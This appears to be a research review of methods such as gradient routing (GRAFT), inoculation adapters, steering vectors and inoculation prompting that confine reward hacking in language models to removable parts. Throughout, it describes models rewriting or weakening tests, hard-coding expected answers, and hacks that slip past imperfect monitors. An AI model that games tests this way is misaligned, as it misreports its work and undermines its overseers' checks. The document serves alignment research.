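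Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate these records on 232 of the tasks and kept the other 99 for testing. They deleted the instruction to hack from the training records, so each hack looked like the agent's own idea. Half the training examples were hacks, and a random fifth of those were labelled. The labelled hacks, 10 of every 100 examples, updated only the forget adapter. The other 90, apart from the 1% used as anchors, updated both adapters, so the retain adapter could still learn from the 40 unlabelled hacks among them.

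Every hack had the same chance of being labelled, so these labels represent a monitor with 20% recall over all hacks and no blind spot. The researchers acknowledge that such errors are easier to deal with than those in the first two experiments. The training examples were also fixed, so the experiment tests whether a few labels can separate a complicated behaviour in a larger model, but not whether GRAFT prevents evasion.

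In testing, the model had up to 64 turns to complete each task, and a language model judged whether it had hacked. A solution counted as correct only if it passed the task's check and the judge did not flag it. The researchers tested each model both normally and with the instruction that Bercovich and colleagues used to elicit hacks.

When told to hack, the GRAFT-trained model hacked on none of the 99 tasks. The original Qwen3-32B hacked on roughly 30%, as did a model trained only on the honest examples, the set that a perfect monitor would leave after filtering. The control without routing hacked on roughly 80%. The GRAFT model's share of correct solutions matched that of the model trained only on honest examples. The researchers read the GRAFT model's attempts and found that it had always tried to solve the task honestly.

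They tested each task only once with this instruction. Zero hacks in 99 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the gap to the other models is far too large to come from chance in sampling the answers. But they trained only one model with each method, and another GRAFT run might have given a different result.

It is also unclear whether developers would want this result. The model is told that it is an authorised tester in an isolated environment and that it should check the grading for weaknesses. It must not solve the task in the normal way, and if it finds no weaknesses, it should stop and report that. The GRAFT-trained model ignored these instructions and solved the tasks anyway. Ward and colleagues note in a footnote that this may be undesirable, and treat the result only as evidence that GRAFT can strongly reduce a tendency. A company that wanted help finding faults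 in its own tests would probably prefer one of the models that hacked when asked.

Perfect filtering left the model about as willing to follow the instruction as it had been before training, whereas GRAFT removed a response that the original model already had. As in the two-parameter model, the retain adapter may have learned to oppose the forget adapter's push towards hacking and kept doing so after that adapter was removed. If so, GRAFT did more here than keep the unwanted behaviour out of the retain adapter.

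Without the instruction to hack, the results do not clearly favour GRAFT. Its hack rate was among the lowest, but every method stayed below about 5% except ordinary training on all the examples and training on only the unlabelled examples. The control without routing was also below that level, and it solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did. So the experiment gives no evidence that routing was necessary for ordinary use.

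Ward and colleagues also compared GRAFT with two inoculation prompts, with *gradient ascent* (training the model away from the labelled hacks), and with an *inoculation adapter*, which learns from the labelled hacks before the main training begins. They report that GRAFT outperformed the inoculation adapter. They ran each method only once, so small differences between the results are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

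The hacks may have been easier to separate because they came from models that had been told to look for loopholes. Bercovich and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how suspicious the records looked. When it could read everything the agent had written, it gave a random hack a higher score than a random honest solution about 97% of the time. When it could see only the agent's actions and their results, it still did so 92% of the time. The hacks therefore had recognisable features in common, perhaps partly because of what those models had been told. The forget adapter could have learned those features from the labelled fifth and responded to them in the rest. Hacks that a model discovers in its own training may look more like its honest work.

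Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments as "limited to small models and simple monitors" in their summary of the work, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They have published their code, but there is no known independent replication or detailed criticism of the GRAFT experiments.

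## Why would flagged cases draw unflagged ones into the same part?

In GRAFT, an unflagged answer updates both adapters, so every hack the monitor misses can teach the retain adapter to hack. How much it learns depends on how many unflagged hacks the policy produces and how far each one moves the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues give three possible reasons why it might learn little:

- *Pre-empted exploration*: the policy produces fewer unflagged hacks, because flagged hacks already pay.
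- *Inoculation*: each unflagged hack causes a smaller update, because the complete model already expects it.
- *Absorption*: the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update.

Cloud and colleagues used "absorption" more broadly in 2024, to include the reduction in error that leaves the rest of the network with less to learn. Ward's team calls this reduction "inoculation" and uses "absorption" only for an unequal split of what remains to be learned.

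### Flagged hacks that already pay

Suppose that of ten answers to the banana question, eight contain "actually" (flagged), one contains "indeed" (unflagged) and one is honest. The mean reward is 1.09, so the "indeed" answer is only 0.01 above average. If a reward penalty had replaced the "actually" answers with honest ones, the "indeed" answer would be 0.09 above.

GRAFT weakens this effect for the retain adapter because it leaves flagged answers out of the mean. The mean of the two unflagged answers is 1.05, which gives "indeed" an advantage of 0.05. The "actually" answers have the same advantage, so "indeed" still doesn't become more likely relative to them in the complete policy. But each sampled "indeed" answer updates the retain adapter more strongly than it would in ordinary GRPO.

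Pre-empted exploration doesn't depend on routing, only on flagged hacks keeping their reward, so it should also occur in training without a monitor. Results on the number puzzles fit this prediction. The starting model rewrote the test in 2.0% of its answers, deleted the rule in 1.6% and changed the puzzle in 0.8%. Ordinary training made rewriting the test the usual behaviour, and with GRAFT the two unflagged hacks never became established. The explanation would fail if an unflagged hack earned more reward than the flagged ones, since training would then push the policy towards it.

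Pre-empted exploration cannot explain why Qwen3-32B learned so little hacking from the Terminal Wrench records, because those examples were fixed in advance. It also cannot explain the results on the small tasks in which the complete policy kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training.

### Smaller updates

In the two-parameter model, the effect of smaller updates depends on the order of the cases. If flagged cases come first, b reaches 1 before any unflagged case appears, so a does not change and removing b eliminates the behaviour.

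If an unflagged case comes first, a single step raises both parameters to 0.5 and the output to 1. Later cases, flagged or unflagged, then have no error, so a stays at 0.5 and removing b leaves half of the behaviour.

Real training mixes the two kinds of case. Let r be the share of cases that the monitor flags, and give flagged cases double weight, as GRAFT does. Over many small steps, a moves in proportion to 1 − r and b in proportion to (1 − r) + 2r, or 1 + r. When the output reaches 1,

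a = (1 − r) / 2

Without routing, *a* would end at 0.5. If the monitor flags a fifth of the cases, *a* ends at 0.4, so removal leaves four fifths as much of the behaviour as it would without routing. This doesn't match the Terminal Wrench experiment well, where routing cut hacking on request from roughly 80% of tasks to none with labels on only a fifth of the hacks. A hack rate need not be proportional to a parameter, so inoculation could still be the whole explanation, but the comparison suggests that smaller errors may not be enough when most hacks have no label.

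Inoculation also requires that learning from flagged hacks makes unflagged ones more probable. Ward and colleagues found some evidence of this when they gave their puzzle-trained Qwen3-8B models programming problems with visible tests. With both adapters on, the models wrote the expected answers directly into their code in 31% of attempts, compared with 9% for the starting model, although the number puzzles offer no opportunity for this hack. Removing the forget adapter lowered the rate to 8%, so the adapter had learned something more general than rewriting one test. However, the effect persisted in only one of five prompts that differed more from those used in training.

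### A larger share for the forget adapter

An unflagged case always changes the parameters a and b equally, even when b has already learned much more, so this model can't show absorption. It can if we change it slightly, making each part's contribution to the output the product of two numbers, one for how strongly its neurons respond to the case and one for how strongly that response affects the output. The gradient for each number is then the error multiplied by the other number, so the part that already responds more strongly learns faster.

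If the two numbers within each part are equal, a small step changes each part's contribution in proportion to its current size. If the removable part contributes 0.09 and the kept part 0.01, 90% of what the model learns from the next unflagged case goes into the removable part.

Write A for the kept part's contribution, B for the removable part's, and A₀ and B₀ for their starting values. With a share r of flagged cases at double weight,

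B / B₀ = (A / A₀)^((1 + r) / (1 − r))

When r is 0.2, the exponent is 1.5. If both contributions start at 0.01, A is about 0.19 by the time the output reaches 1, less than half of the 0.4 in the simpler model. If both start at 0.0001, the removable part has longer to extend its lead, and A ends at about 0.045. Flagging a modest share of hacks can therefore produce a large separation, provided that both parts start with almost none of the behaviour. But if the kept part gets ahead first, the same effect gives it most of the learning from unflagged hacks.

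GRAFT's adapters have many neurons, however, and the same ones need not respond to flagged and unflagged hacks.

When Ward and colleagues swapped the flagged and unflagged words in the addition task, the deployed model hacked at a rate of about 60%, possibly because the kept part learned to hack before the removable part did. The untrained model used at least one rewarded word in 14.7% of its answers, but the reversed monitor caught only the 2.8% that had such a word and no "indeed", or about one hack in five.

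In object_qa, the monitor also caught only one hack in five at the start, yet GRAFT worked. This may be because the monitor flags any object_qa answer with two rewarded words, whereas adding "indeed" to a flagged answer in the reversed addition task removes the flag. As the policy learns to combine words for a larger bonus, the flagged share would therefore tend to rise in object_qa and fall in the reversed task. Ward's team similarly says that results in two other tasks mostly held up under the same swap because a substantial share of the hacks remained detectable.

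### Stories with missing labels

The tree-story experiment by Cloud and colleagues gave early evidence that routing can cope with missing labels. They trained models with 28 million parameters on 400,000 children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests, and varied how many of these tree stories were labelled. Every method treated unlabelled tree stories as ordinary ones. They measured how much each method raised the model's loss on tree stories, then trained the model on 64 tree stories and measured the loss again.

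When every tree story had a label, filtering resisted this retraining best. When any labels were missing, routing raised the loss more than filtering did, both before and after retraining. But routing also worsened performance on other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text routed. Separate experts failed on the same stories, which fits both inoculation and absorption, since both require the removable part to be active on unlabelled cases.

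The negative weights in this experiment make the result harder to interpret. In the two-parameter model, if about 57% of cases had labels, a weight of −0.75 would cancel everything the parameter a learns from unlabelled cases, even without any absorption. Only the words most specific to tree stories had weights near −0.75, but some text from the finished model does look like suppression. It continued one story with "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", leaving out the noun after "big". A model trained without tree stories wrote grammatical, if odd, text about an oak tree. The team's preliminary loss measurements had suggested that suppression was not the cause, so the evidence is mixed.

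Two other experiments by the same team are closer to a monitor with a blind spot, because the labels covered only certain words. In a model with 303 million parameters, the team routed the word "California" to a single entry in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. After training, that entry was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. This shows that related words came to share a location, but it does not show that the rest of the network failed to learn them.

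In the virology experiment, the researchers routed 20 words, removed the chosen neurons, repaired the model with ordinary text, and then retrained it on two virology passages. On virology text, the model's loss was still 0.18 higher than before the removal, compared with 0.03 higher on ordinary text. With the 20 routed words excluded, the virology increase was still 0.17, so the removal had also affected words that the researchers had not routed.

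### Measuring leakage with Spanish stories

Shilov and colleagues measured what the kept part learns from missed cases, using a version of gradient routing they call *Selective Gradient Masking*. They trained models on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, aiming to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. The largest model had 64 million parameters, and its removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feedforward neurons in each layer.

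Stories labelled as Spanish updated only the removable part. An uncertain group, mostly English stories when the labels were good, updated the whole network. To simulate a detector that misses cases, the researchers moved a random share of the Spanish stories into the uncertain group. The kept part had a weight of 0 on stories labelled as Spanish, so this design avoids the problem with negative weights.

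Filtering lost much of its effect when even a little Spanish got through, whereas masking declined more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish missed, the masked model came close to one that had seen no Spanish. It learned English less efficiently, and finished training about as good at English as the filtered model had been four fifths of the way through. The researchers also varied how often English stories were wrongly labelled as Spanish. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering in most of these conditions, but not when the detector caught every Spanish story.

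To measure leakage, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. They found how much Spanish an ordinary model needed to match each masked model's loss on Spanish, then divided this by the amount of Spanish the detector had missed. When the detector missed a fifth of the Spanish, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish missed.

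These leakage figures may be too low. Removing part of a model can make it assign far too little probability to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model retains some knowledge of Spanish. In their other measurements, the researchers corrected for this by fitting one number for each token in the vocabulary. They left the correction out of the leakage measurements to simplify the comparison between model sizes.

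Leakage was lower in larger models, across four sizes from 8 to 64 million parameters. The larger models also trained on more text, so the trend does not isolate the effect of size. Roland and colleagues adjusted their results for the computation used in training, and they caution that in absolute terms their larger models were still better at the capabilities they had tried to remove.

The missed Spanish stories were a random sample, like the labelled hacks in the Terminal Wrench experiment. A blind spot is harder to deal with because the missed cases may have features the removable part has never learned. The biology experiment was somewhat closer to a blind spot, because Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's own topic labels for whole articles, which left biology in articles on medicine or chemistry unlabelled. For the same general performance, masking removed more biology knowledge than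 filtering did, whether the filter removed only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

### Restoring removed knowledge

A high loss after removal can also mean that the knowledge is still in the model but suppressed. Suppressed knowledge usually returns quickly with further training. To test for this, Shilov and colleagues trained all the parameters of their models with biology removed on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the steps each model needed to match the biology loss of a model with nothing removed.

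| How they removed the biology | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and related articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts a fully trained model's internal activity on the unwanted text. Masking's effect lasted seven times as long as RMU's and about as long as filtering's.

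The masked model was slightly worse at general text, so it might have been slower to learn anything. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about the same general performance. The masked model took about as long to relearn biology as a model trained with only biology articles filtered out. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been only superficially removed. In a summary of the work by Roland's team, the AI company Anthropic reports a similar result for the team's removable modules, which resisted relearning about as well as filtering did.

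The slow relearning is good evidence that the kept part did not have hidden knowledge of most of the biology. We can't tell from it whether inoculation or absorption was responsible, because either would leave the kept part without that knowledge.

### Gradient sizes

If absorption occurs, an unlabelled Spanish story should mainly change the removable part. To test this, Shilov and colleagues took individual stories and, without masking, measured the length of each part's gradient divided by the length of that part's list of parameters. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the removable part, and English stories produced larger ones in the kept part. The researchers took this as evidence for absorption.

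The result for the kept part is less convincing. Its gradients were only slightly larger for English stories than for Spanish ones. If absorption protected the kept part, Spanish stories should move it much less than English ones do. The researchers suggest that the direction of a gradient may matter more than its length. They also used a model trained with perfect labels, so the measurement doesn't show what happens while the network trains on missed Spanish stories. Because the removable part is so small, its gradient may be large for its size but still a small fraction of the total.

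Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in exploratory runs on small reinforcement-learning tasks and found no strong separation between the adapters. They describe their evidence for absorption as weak and give no figures for these runs. In the gridworld control with a fixed, equal mixture, the experts began to specialise but then became more alike, which also counts against strong absorption.

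Part of the difference from the Spanish stories may come from how little a hack changes the text. English and Spanish differ in nearly every word, but "A banana is indeed yellow" differs from an honest answer by only one word, so most of its gradient may have nothing to do with hacking. Measuring only the part of the gradient that comes from "indeed" might reveal a separation that doesn't show up in the gradient for the whole answer.

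### Telling the explanations apart

| Experiment | Fewer unflagged hacks | Smaller updates | Larger share for the removable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles | Could be sufficient | Possible | Possible |
| Small tasks with persistent unflagged hacks | Not sufficient | Possible | Possible, but gradients did not separate strongly |
| Terminal Wrench | Does not apply | Possible, but seems too weak alone | Possible, not measured |
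| Spanish stories | Does not apply | Possible | Some support from gradient sizes |

GRAFT outperformed the inoculation adapter in the Terminal Wrench experiment, so Ward and colleagues conclude that inoculation by a fixed adapter doesn't fully explain GRAFT's effect. But this result doesn't establish absorption, because letting b continue to learn halves the leakage even when a and b split every update equally. Suppose b has reached 0.8 when the unflagged cases arrive. If b is fixed, a has to learn the remaining 0.2, but if b can still learn, each parameter learns 0.1.

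None of the three mechanisms explains why, in some of the small tasks, hacking in the deployment configuration fell only after the reward had levelled off. They limit what the retain adapter learns but don't make it unlearn anything. The anchor updates might make it unlearn hacking, because in those tasks they penalised flagged hacks with the forget adapter off. If a and b are both 0.5, an anchor case pushes a alone towards 0, lowering it to 0.25, and the next ordinary case raises both by 0.125 to restore the output. Repeating this moves the behaviour from a to b. This would also reduce unflagged hacking if the retain adapter used the same features for both kinds of hack.

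Researchers could test this more directly by taking a model whose forget adapter has already learned from flagged hacks, making three copies, and training each on the same fixed set of unflagged hacks. The forget adapter would be off in the first copy, on but frozen in the second, and on and still learning in the third. Once all three copies fitted the hacks equally well, the researchers would measure how often each one hacked with only its retain adapter on. If the copy trained with a frozen forget adapter hacked less than the copy trained with it off, that would be evidence of inoculation. If the two adapters share updates equally, letting the forget adapter learn should roughly halve what the retain adapter picks up, so a much larger reduction would be evidence of absorption. Using a fixed set of hacks rules out pre-empted exploration as an explanation, and researchers could measure that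 separately by counting the unflagged hacks the policy produces during ordinary training.

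## Which other methods give the behaviour a removable carrier?

GRAFT's forget adapter starts without the hacking behaviour and learns it as flagged answers arrive. In other methods, developers can supply the unwanted behaviour themselves through an extra adapter, a vector or an instruction, then remove it after training. Ward and colleagues group GRAFT with these methods and describe the forget adapter as an inoculation adapter that learns during training.

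All of these methods rely on inoculation, which means that a model updates less on text to which it already assigns a high probability. If the model assigns probability p to the next token of a training example, the push to raise that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. For example, if the model assigns "actually" a probability of 1% where a training example contains it, the push is 0.99. If a temporary addition to the model raises that probability to 90%, the push falls to 0.1, so the rest of the model learns about a tenth as much from that word.

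### Security vectors

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, used this idea to protect safety-trained models from harmful training data. Companies often let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples can undo its safety training. The team trained a LoRA adapter, which they called a *security vector*, on 100 harmful questions and answers. They then froze the adapter, left it on while they fine-tuned the model's own parameters on new data, and switched it off afterwards.

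The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat. After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 other harmful examples, a judge model gave the worst possible score to 55% of the model's answers to harmful requests. With the security vector on during training, the figure was 0%, even though training ran longer to give the model more opportunity to learn the behaviour. When the training data also included a harmless task, memorising facts about invented people, the model learned that task perfectly and still refused harmful requests.

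The method needs examples of the bad behaviour in advance but no labels on the new data. Here the 100 examples came from the same collection as the 1,000, so the vector was likely to match them. Ten other training examples contained nothing harmful but taught the model to be an "absolutely obedient agent". After ordinary fine-tuning on those ten, the model got the worst score on 60% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning with the vector switched on, it got that score on none. The vector didn't block everything the examples taught. The protected model started calling itself by the agent's name, but it refused to explain how to shoplift.

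A frozen vector may stop working as the model around it changes. Zhou and colleagues anticipated this, so they alternated between updating the vector and updating the model while preparing the vector. The protection still weakened when they later fine-tuned the model at five times the learning rate used to prepare the vector. A new vector prepared at the higher rate restored the protection.

### Inoculation adapters

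*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) deals with training data that teaches a wanted and an unwanted trait at once. In one test, the data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without developing *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

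Their method has three steps:

1. They train a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. For the French test, they had another model rewrite 5,000 ordinary chat answers to be grossly misaligned.
2. They freeze this inoculation adapter and train a second one, the *task adapter*, on the mixed data with both adapters on.
3. They discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with only the task adapter.

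The researchers ran nine such tests on models from five families, with unwanted traits that included flattery, hate speech and a poetic style. In the French test, the method reduced misalignment more than an instruction to misbehave did, and the model learned about as much French. On average over the nine tests, the simple inoculation adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but also weakened the wanted one somewhat. The uncertainty was large, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion beyond their own tests. If anything, the comparison favoured the older methods, because in four tests the researchers picked the best of three instructions and the best of three steering vectors, whereas they always used the first inoculation adapter they trained.

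One test used a cipher that the model could not write on request. The training answers were in French, encoded by shifting the first letter of each word seven places along the alphabet, the second letter eight places, and so on, so "oui" became "vcr". The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. An instruction to use the cipher didn't prevent the model from learning it, presumably because the model couldn't follow the instruction. An adapter can learn the cipher from examples, and the models trained with one learned to answer in French without reliably picking up the cipher, even though that training included no unencoded French words. This matters for reward hacking because a policy may discover hacks during training that it could not have produced when asked.

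Riché and colleagues also found that adapters trained on the same questions as the task data suppressed the trait no better, on average, than adapters trained on unrelated questions. But the adapter did have to be trained on the unwanted trait. A frozen adapter filled with random numbers of the same overall size gave about the same result as no intervention. One trained on a different trait, such as writing in capitals when the unwanted trait was misalignment, helped in some tests but suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the right adapter did. Developers could therefore prepare a carrier without knowing which tasks the model will train on, but they would need to know what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

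### Gates on a fixed adapter

An adapter that is always on can push in the wrong direction on honest examples. Suppose it gives "actually" a probability of 90% at a point where the honest answer has "yellow". "Yellow" then has a probability of at most 10%, so training pushes strongly towards it and changes the parameters that the developers mean to keep so that they counteract the carrier. As in the two-parameter model with a negative weight, that change remains after the carrier is removed, and it might distort the model's behaviour in similar situations. Reinforcement learning produces a mixture of honest answers and hacks, but Riché and colleagues used data in which the two traits appeared together, so their tests hardly cover this case.

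They did try letting the model adjust how strongly the carrier acts. An ordinary LoRA adapter turns its input x into a short list of numbers, Ax, and then turns that list back into a long one with a second table, B. The gated version computes

g = σ(Wx + c)

B(g ⊙ Ax)

where W and c are trainable and σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Every entry of g scales one entry of Ax, so the gate can turn parts of the carrier down on some inputs and not on others. A and B stay frozen. The gates start half open and learn at 30 times the rate of the task adapter, so that they adjust before the task adapter has learned much.

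A second version also multiplies the task adapter's numbers by 1 − g. The task adapter then has less influence on the output and receives smaller gradients where the gate opens the carrier. The formula resembles the mixture of two experts in the gridworld, except that here one expert is frozen and the gate is trained without labels.

The gates recovered much of the lost learning but weakened suppression. The first version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering did and suppressed the unwanted trait more. The second kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training on the mixed data did, and suppressed the unwanted trait nearly as much as preventative steering did. With the second version, certain prompts also brought the unwanted trait back more easily, even with both the carrier and the gates discarded.

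### Preventative steering

The carrier can be as small as a single list of numbers. Chen and colleagues introduced *preventative steering* in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity that goes with some trait, such as flattery. Developers add it to the activations at one layer throughout training:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at a position in the text, v is the steering vector, and α is its strength. The steering vector is removed at deployment.

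Riché and colleagues followed the published recipe to build a vector. They wrote five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction to show the trait and one to show its opposite. They sampled answers to 50 questions under both and used a judge model to discard pairs of answers that didn't show the intended contrast. The vector is the average activation under the trait instructions minus the average under the opposite instructions.

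This recipe requires a model that can already show the trait when told to. In the three tests where the model could not do so reliably, every pair failed the judge's check. The researchers then kept the pairs with the largest contrast, however weak, and the resulting vectors worked well in two of the three tests. Ward and colleagues took their vector from the number-puzzle model's own answers, subtracting the average activation on honest answers from the average on hacks. This method needs no suitable instruction, but someone has to identify some hacks before reinforcement learning begins. The model still learned to hack with this vector, though less than without it.

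A steering vector adds the same numbers at every position, whatever the text. It can make a model more likely to cheat, but unlike an adapter, it can't contain a procedure with several steps.

### Instructions as carriers

In October 2025, two groups introduced inoculation prompting, in which the carrier is the instruction to misbehave. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the answer a visible test expected. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than when it was trained without the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always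 speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals.

The results depend on the wording of the instruction. In a test on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. This pattern didn't hold in a fifth case, where none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen-2-7B cheat on the programming problems, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned.

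One explanation is that the model learns to cheat only when the instruction is present. Because the instruction is just text, whatever the model learns about cheating is stored in the parameters the developers keep. Leaving out the instruction removes one cue for the behaviour, but similar cues may still bring it back. In *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious were still misaligned under some harmless system prompts. Riché and colleagues found that even a prompt telling the model not to do something could bring back the behaviour. With their simple inoculation adapter, they found no such effect beyond what the untrained model showed. They also found no other triggers in an automated search, though they consider this weak evidence.

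In reinforcement learning, an instruction to hack also changes which answers the policy learns from. On the number puzzles, a hack and a correct solution earn the same reward. If the instruction makes the policy hack in all 16 answers to a puzzle, every answer earns the same reward and has an advantage of zero, so the policy learns no arithmetic from them. *Recontextualisation*, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses different prompts for sampling and for updating. The policy answers under a prompt that discourages the behaviour, and the program computes the update as if the prompt had encouraged it. Hacks then appear less often, and the model assigns those that do appear a higher probability under the update prompt than under the sampling prompt.

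Inoculation prompting can also limit the side effects of reward hacking without stopping the hacking. Riché and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, who told a model during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but it showed 75–90% less of the wider misalignment that otherwise followed.

### Two adapters without flags

A 2026 blog post, which Ward and colleagues mention as concurrent work, describes an attempt to create a carrier that learns during training without a monitor. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on the hackable programming problems that Wong and colleagues used.

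The author first tried using a steering vector in place of the monitor. The author wrote pairs of hacking and honest solutions, took the average difference between the model's activations on them, and routed each answer's gradient according to how closely it matched that difference. Hacking fell to zero after removal, compared with 32% for training without routing, but a vector made from texts about vampires and werewolves did just as well. To save time, the author had inserted hacks written by another model into each batch, and the vectors probably separated the two models' writing. Once the hacks came from the model itself, no vector made without labels could reliably identify them.

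The second version dropped routing, so every answer updated two LoRA adapters. One adapter started from the hack-minus-honest direction and the other from its opposite. Adapters that start out different can learn different things from the same answer.

With both adapters on, the trained model hacked in 53% of its answers. Resetting the hack-oriented adapter to its starting values reduced this to 19.5%, and the model then solved 17% of the problems. When the author swapped the two starting directions, the deployed model hacked 22% of the time and solved 15%. If the starting directions had sorted the behaviours well, the swap should have made the result much worse. Much of the drop in hacking may come from discarding half of what the model had learned, as in Ward and colleagues' control without routing. The author calls the result partial and notes that methods with labels do better. The author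 also had the computing power for only small runs, with tests on 32 problems.

### Fixed and learned carriers

| Method | Carrier | When it acquires the behaviour | What developers must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vector | LoRA adapter | Before training | Examples of the behaviour |
| Inoculation adapter | LoRA adapter, with or without gates | Before training; gates adjust its strength during training | Examples of the behaviour |
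| Preventative steering | Vector added at one layer | Before training | Contrasting answers |
| Inoculation prompting | Instruction in the prompt | Relies on what the model already associates with the instruction | A description of the behaviour |
| Recontextualisation | Instruction, changed between sampling and updating | As above | A description of the behaviour |
| Opposite starting directions | LoRA adapter | During training | Pairs of hacking and honest solutions |
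| GRAFT | MLP adapter | During training | A monitor that flags some cases |

With a fixed carrier, developers don't have to judge any answers during training, so a monitor's mistakes can't cause what the model learns from honest work to be stored in the part they will delete. The carrier also acts from the first training step, whereas GRAFT's two adapters at first learn equally from an unflagged hack.

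But the developers have to guess what the policy will learn. Suppose the carrier is an adapter prepared to rewrite the test in the number puzzles, and training then leads the policy to delete the rule about using each number once. If the carrier makes that deletion more likely too, it still offers some protection. If it doesn't, the task adapter learns all of the deletion, as it would without a carrier. The carrier is frozen, so it can't learn the new behaviour however often the policy repeats it. Developers who thought of the deletion in time could add examples of it when preparing the carrier, but they could then usually have a monitor check for it as well.

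GRAFT's forget adapter can learn new hacks as the policy changes, because every flagged answer trains it on the policy's current behaviour. But if the monitor flags nothing related to a new hack, both adapters learn the hack from the same answers, and nothing in the method makes the removable forget adapter learn it ahead of the retain adapter.

GRAFT outperformed the inoculation adapter in the Terminal Wrench experiment, with a single run of each, even though the experiment should have suited a fixed carrier because no new kind of hack could emerge during training. Zhou, Riché and their colleagues tested their adapters only in supervised fine-tuning, so there is little evidence on how well a frozen adapter works when the policy generates its own training data.

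Developers could combine the approaches by first training the forget adapter on known hacks, then letting it keep learning from flagged answers. It would start out better at hacking than the retain adapter and could still learn new hacks as the policy developed them. But the policy would also hack from the start, leaving fewer honest solutions for the retain adapter to learn the task from. Sampling some answers with the forget adapter off, as the anchor updates already do, might make up for this if the monitor or the task kept hacks out of those answers.

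## Can the isolated part be inspected?

Developers can inspect a forget adapter as well as delete it. They can run it to see what it has learned, which Ward and colleagues have tried. They could also monitor its activity while the model works and use that as an alarm, but this is still only a suggestion. Isolation might also keep misbehaviour visible, because training does not push a part to hide what it does if no penalty reaches it. The evidence for this comes from a different design, which separates a model's reasoning from its final answer.

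### Running the forget adapter

Developers can switch each adapter on or off separately, so they can compare versions of the model that differ in one part. If hacking falls when they switch off the forget adapter, the complete model's hacking depended on that adapter. If the starting model hacks more with only the forget adapter added, that adapter is enough by itself to produce the behaviour.

Ward and colleagues measured both at intervals while training Qwen3-8B on the number puzzles, and concluded that the hacking was entirely in the forget adapter by the end of training. They treat the version with only the forget adapter on as a diagnostic, not as something to deploy.

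A low hack rate in that version would have been harder to interpret. The forget adapter never trains alone, since every answer that updates it comes from a policy with both adapters on. It may depend on features that the retain adapter supplies, in which case it could appear harmless by itself but still cause hacking in the complete model. Cloud and colleagues warned of a similar mismatch for the part that remains after removal.

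Developers can also turn an isolated part up or down. Roland and colleagues multiplied the output of one of their knowledge modules by a number between 0 and 1. As they raised the number, the module's capability returned, up to the level of an ordinary model, while performance on general text stayed the same. Cloud and colleagues had earlier made a model write about California by adding a value to the single entry they had trained to represent "California", whereas an ordinary steering vector needs a value for every entry in the list.

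For GRAFT, this would mean computing

MLP(x) + g_R(x) + s · g_F(x)

and varying s. The published results cover only s = 0 and s = 1. A value above 1 might bring out hacks that are too rare to notice at normal strength, though it might also produce nonsense.

### Hacks on unfamiliar tasks

Running the isolated part is most useful if it reveals a hack the developers had not thought of, because they can then teach the monitor to catch it. Ward and colleagues came close to this when they gave their puzzle-trained models two sets of Python problems. HumanEval is a standard collection of short exercises, and LeetCode-Hackable is a version of the LeetCode problems that a model can cheat on. Both sets used nearly the same format as the puzzles, with one file for the solution and another for the tests, and the models could edit both files.

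They compared the complete policy with the deployed one and did not run the forget adapter alone. The share of attempts that hacked was as follows:

| Model | LeetCode-Hackable | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 39.6% | 8.7% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | 24.5% | 3.0% |
| Reward penalty | 39.3% | 7.4% |

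On HumanEval, the complete policy mostly replaced the tests with ones that accept anything, the hack it had practised on the puzzles. On LeetCode-Hackable, it mostly hard-coded the expected answers to the visible tests, which it could not have practised on the puzzles. Developers could discover this broader tendency by switching the forget adapter on and reading the results.

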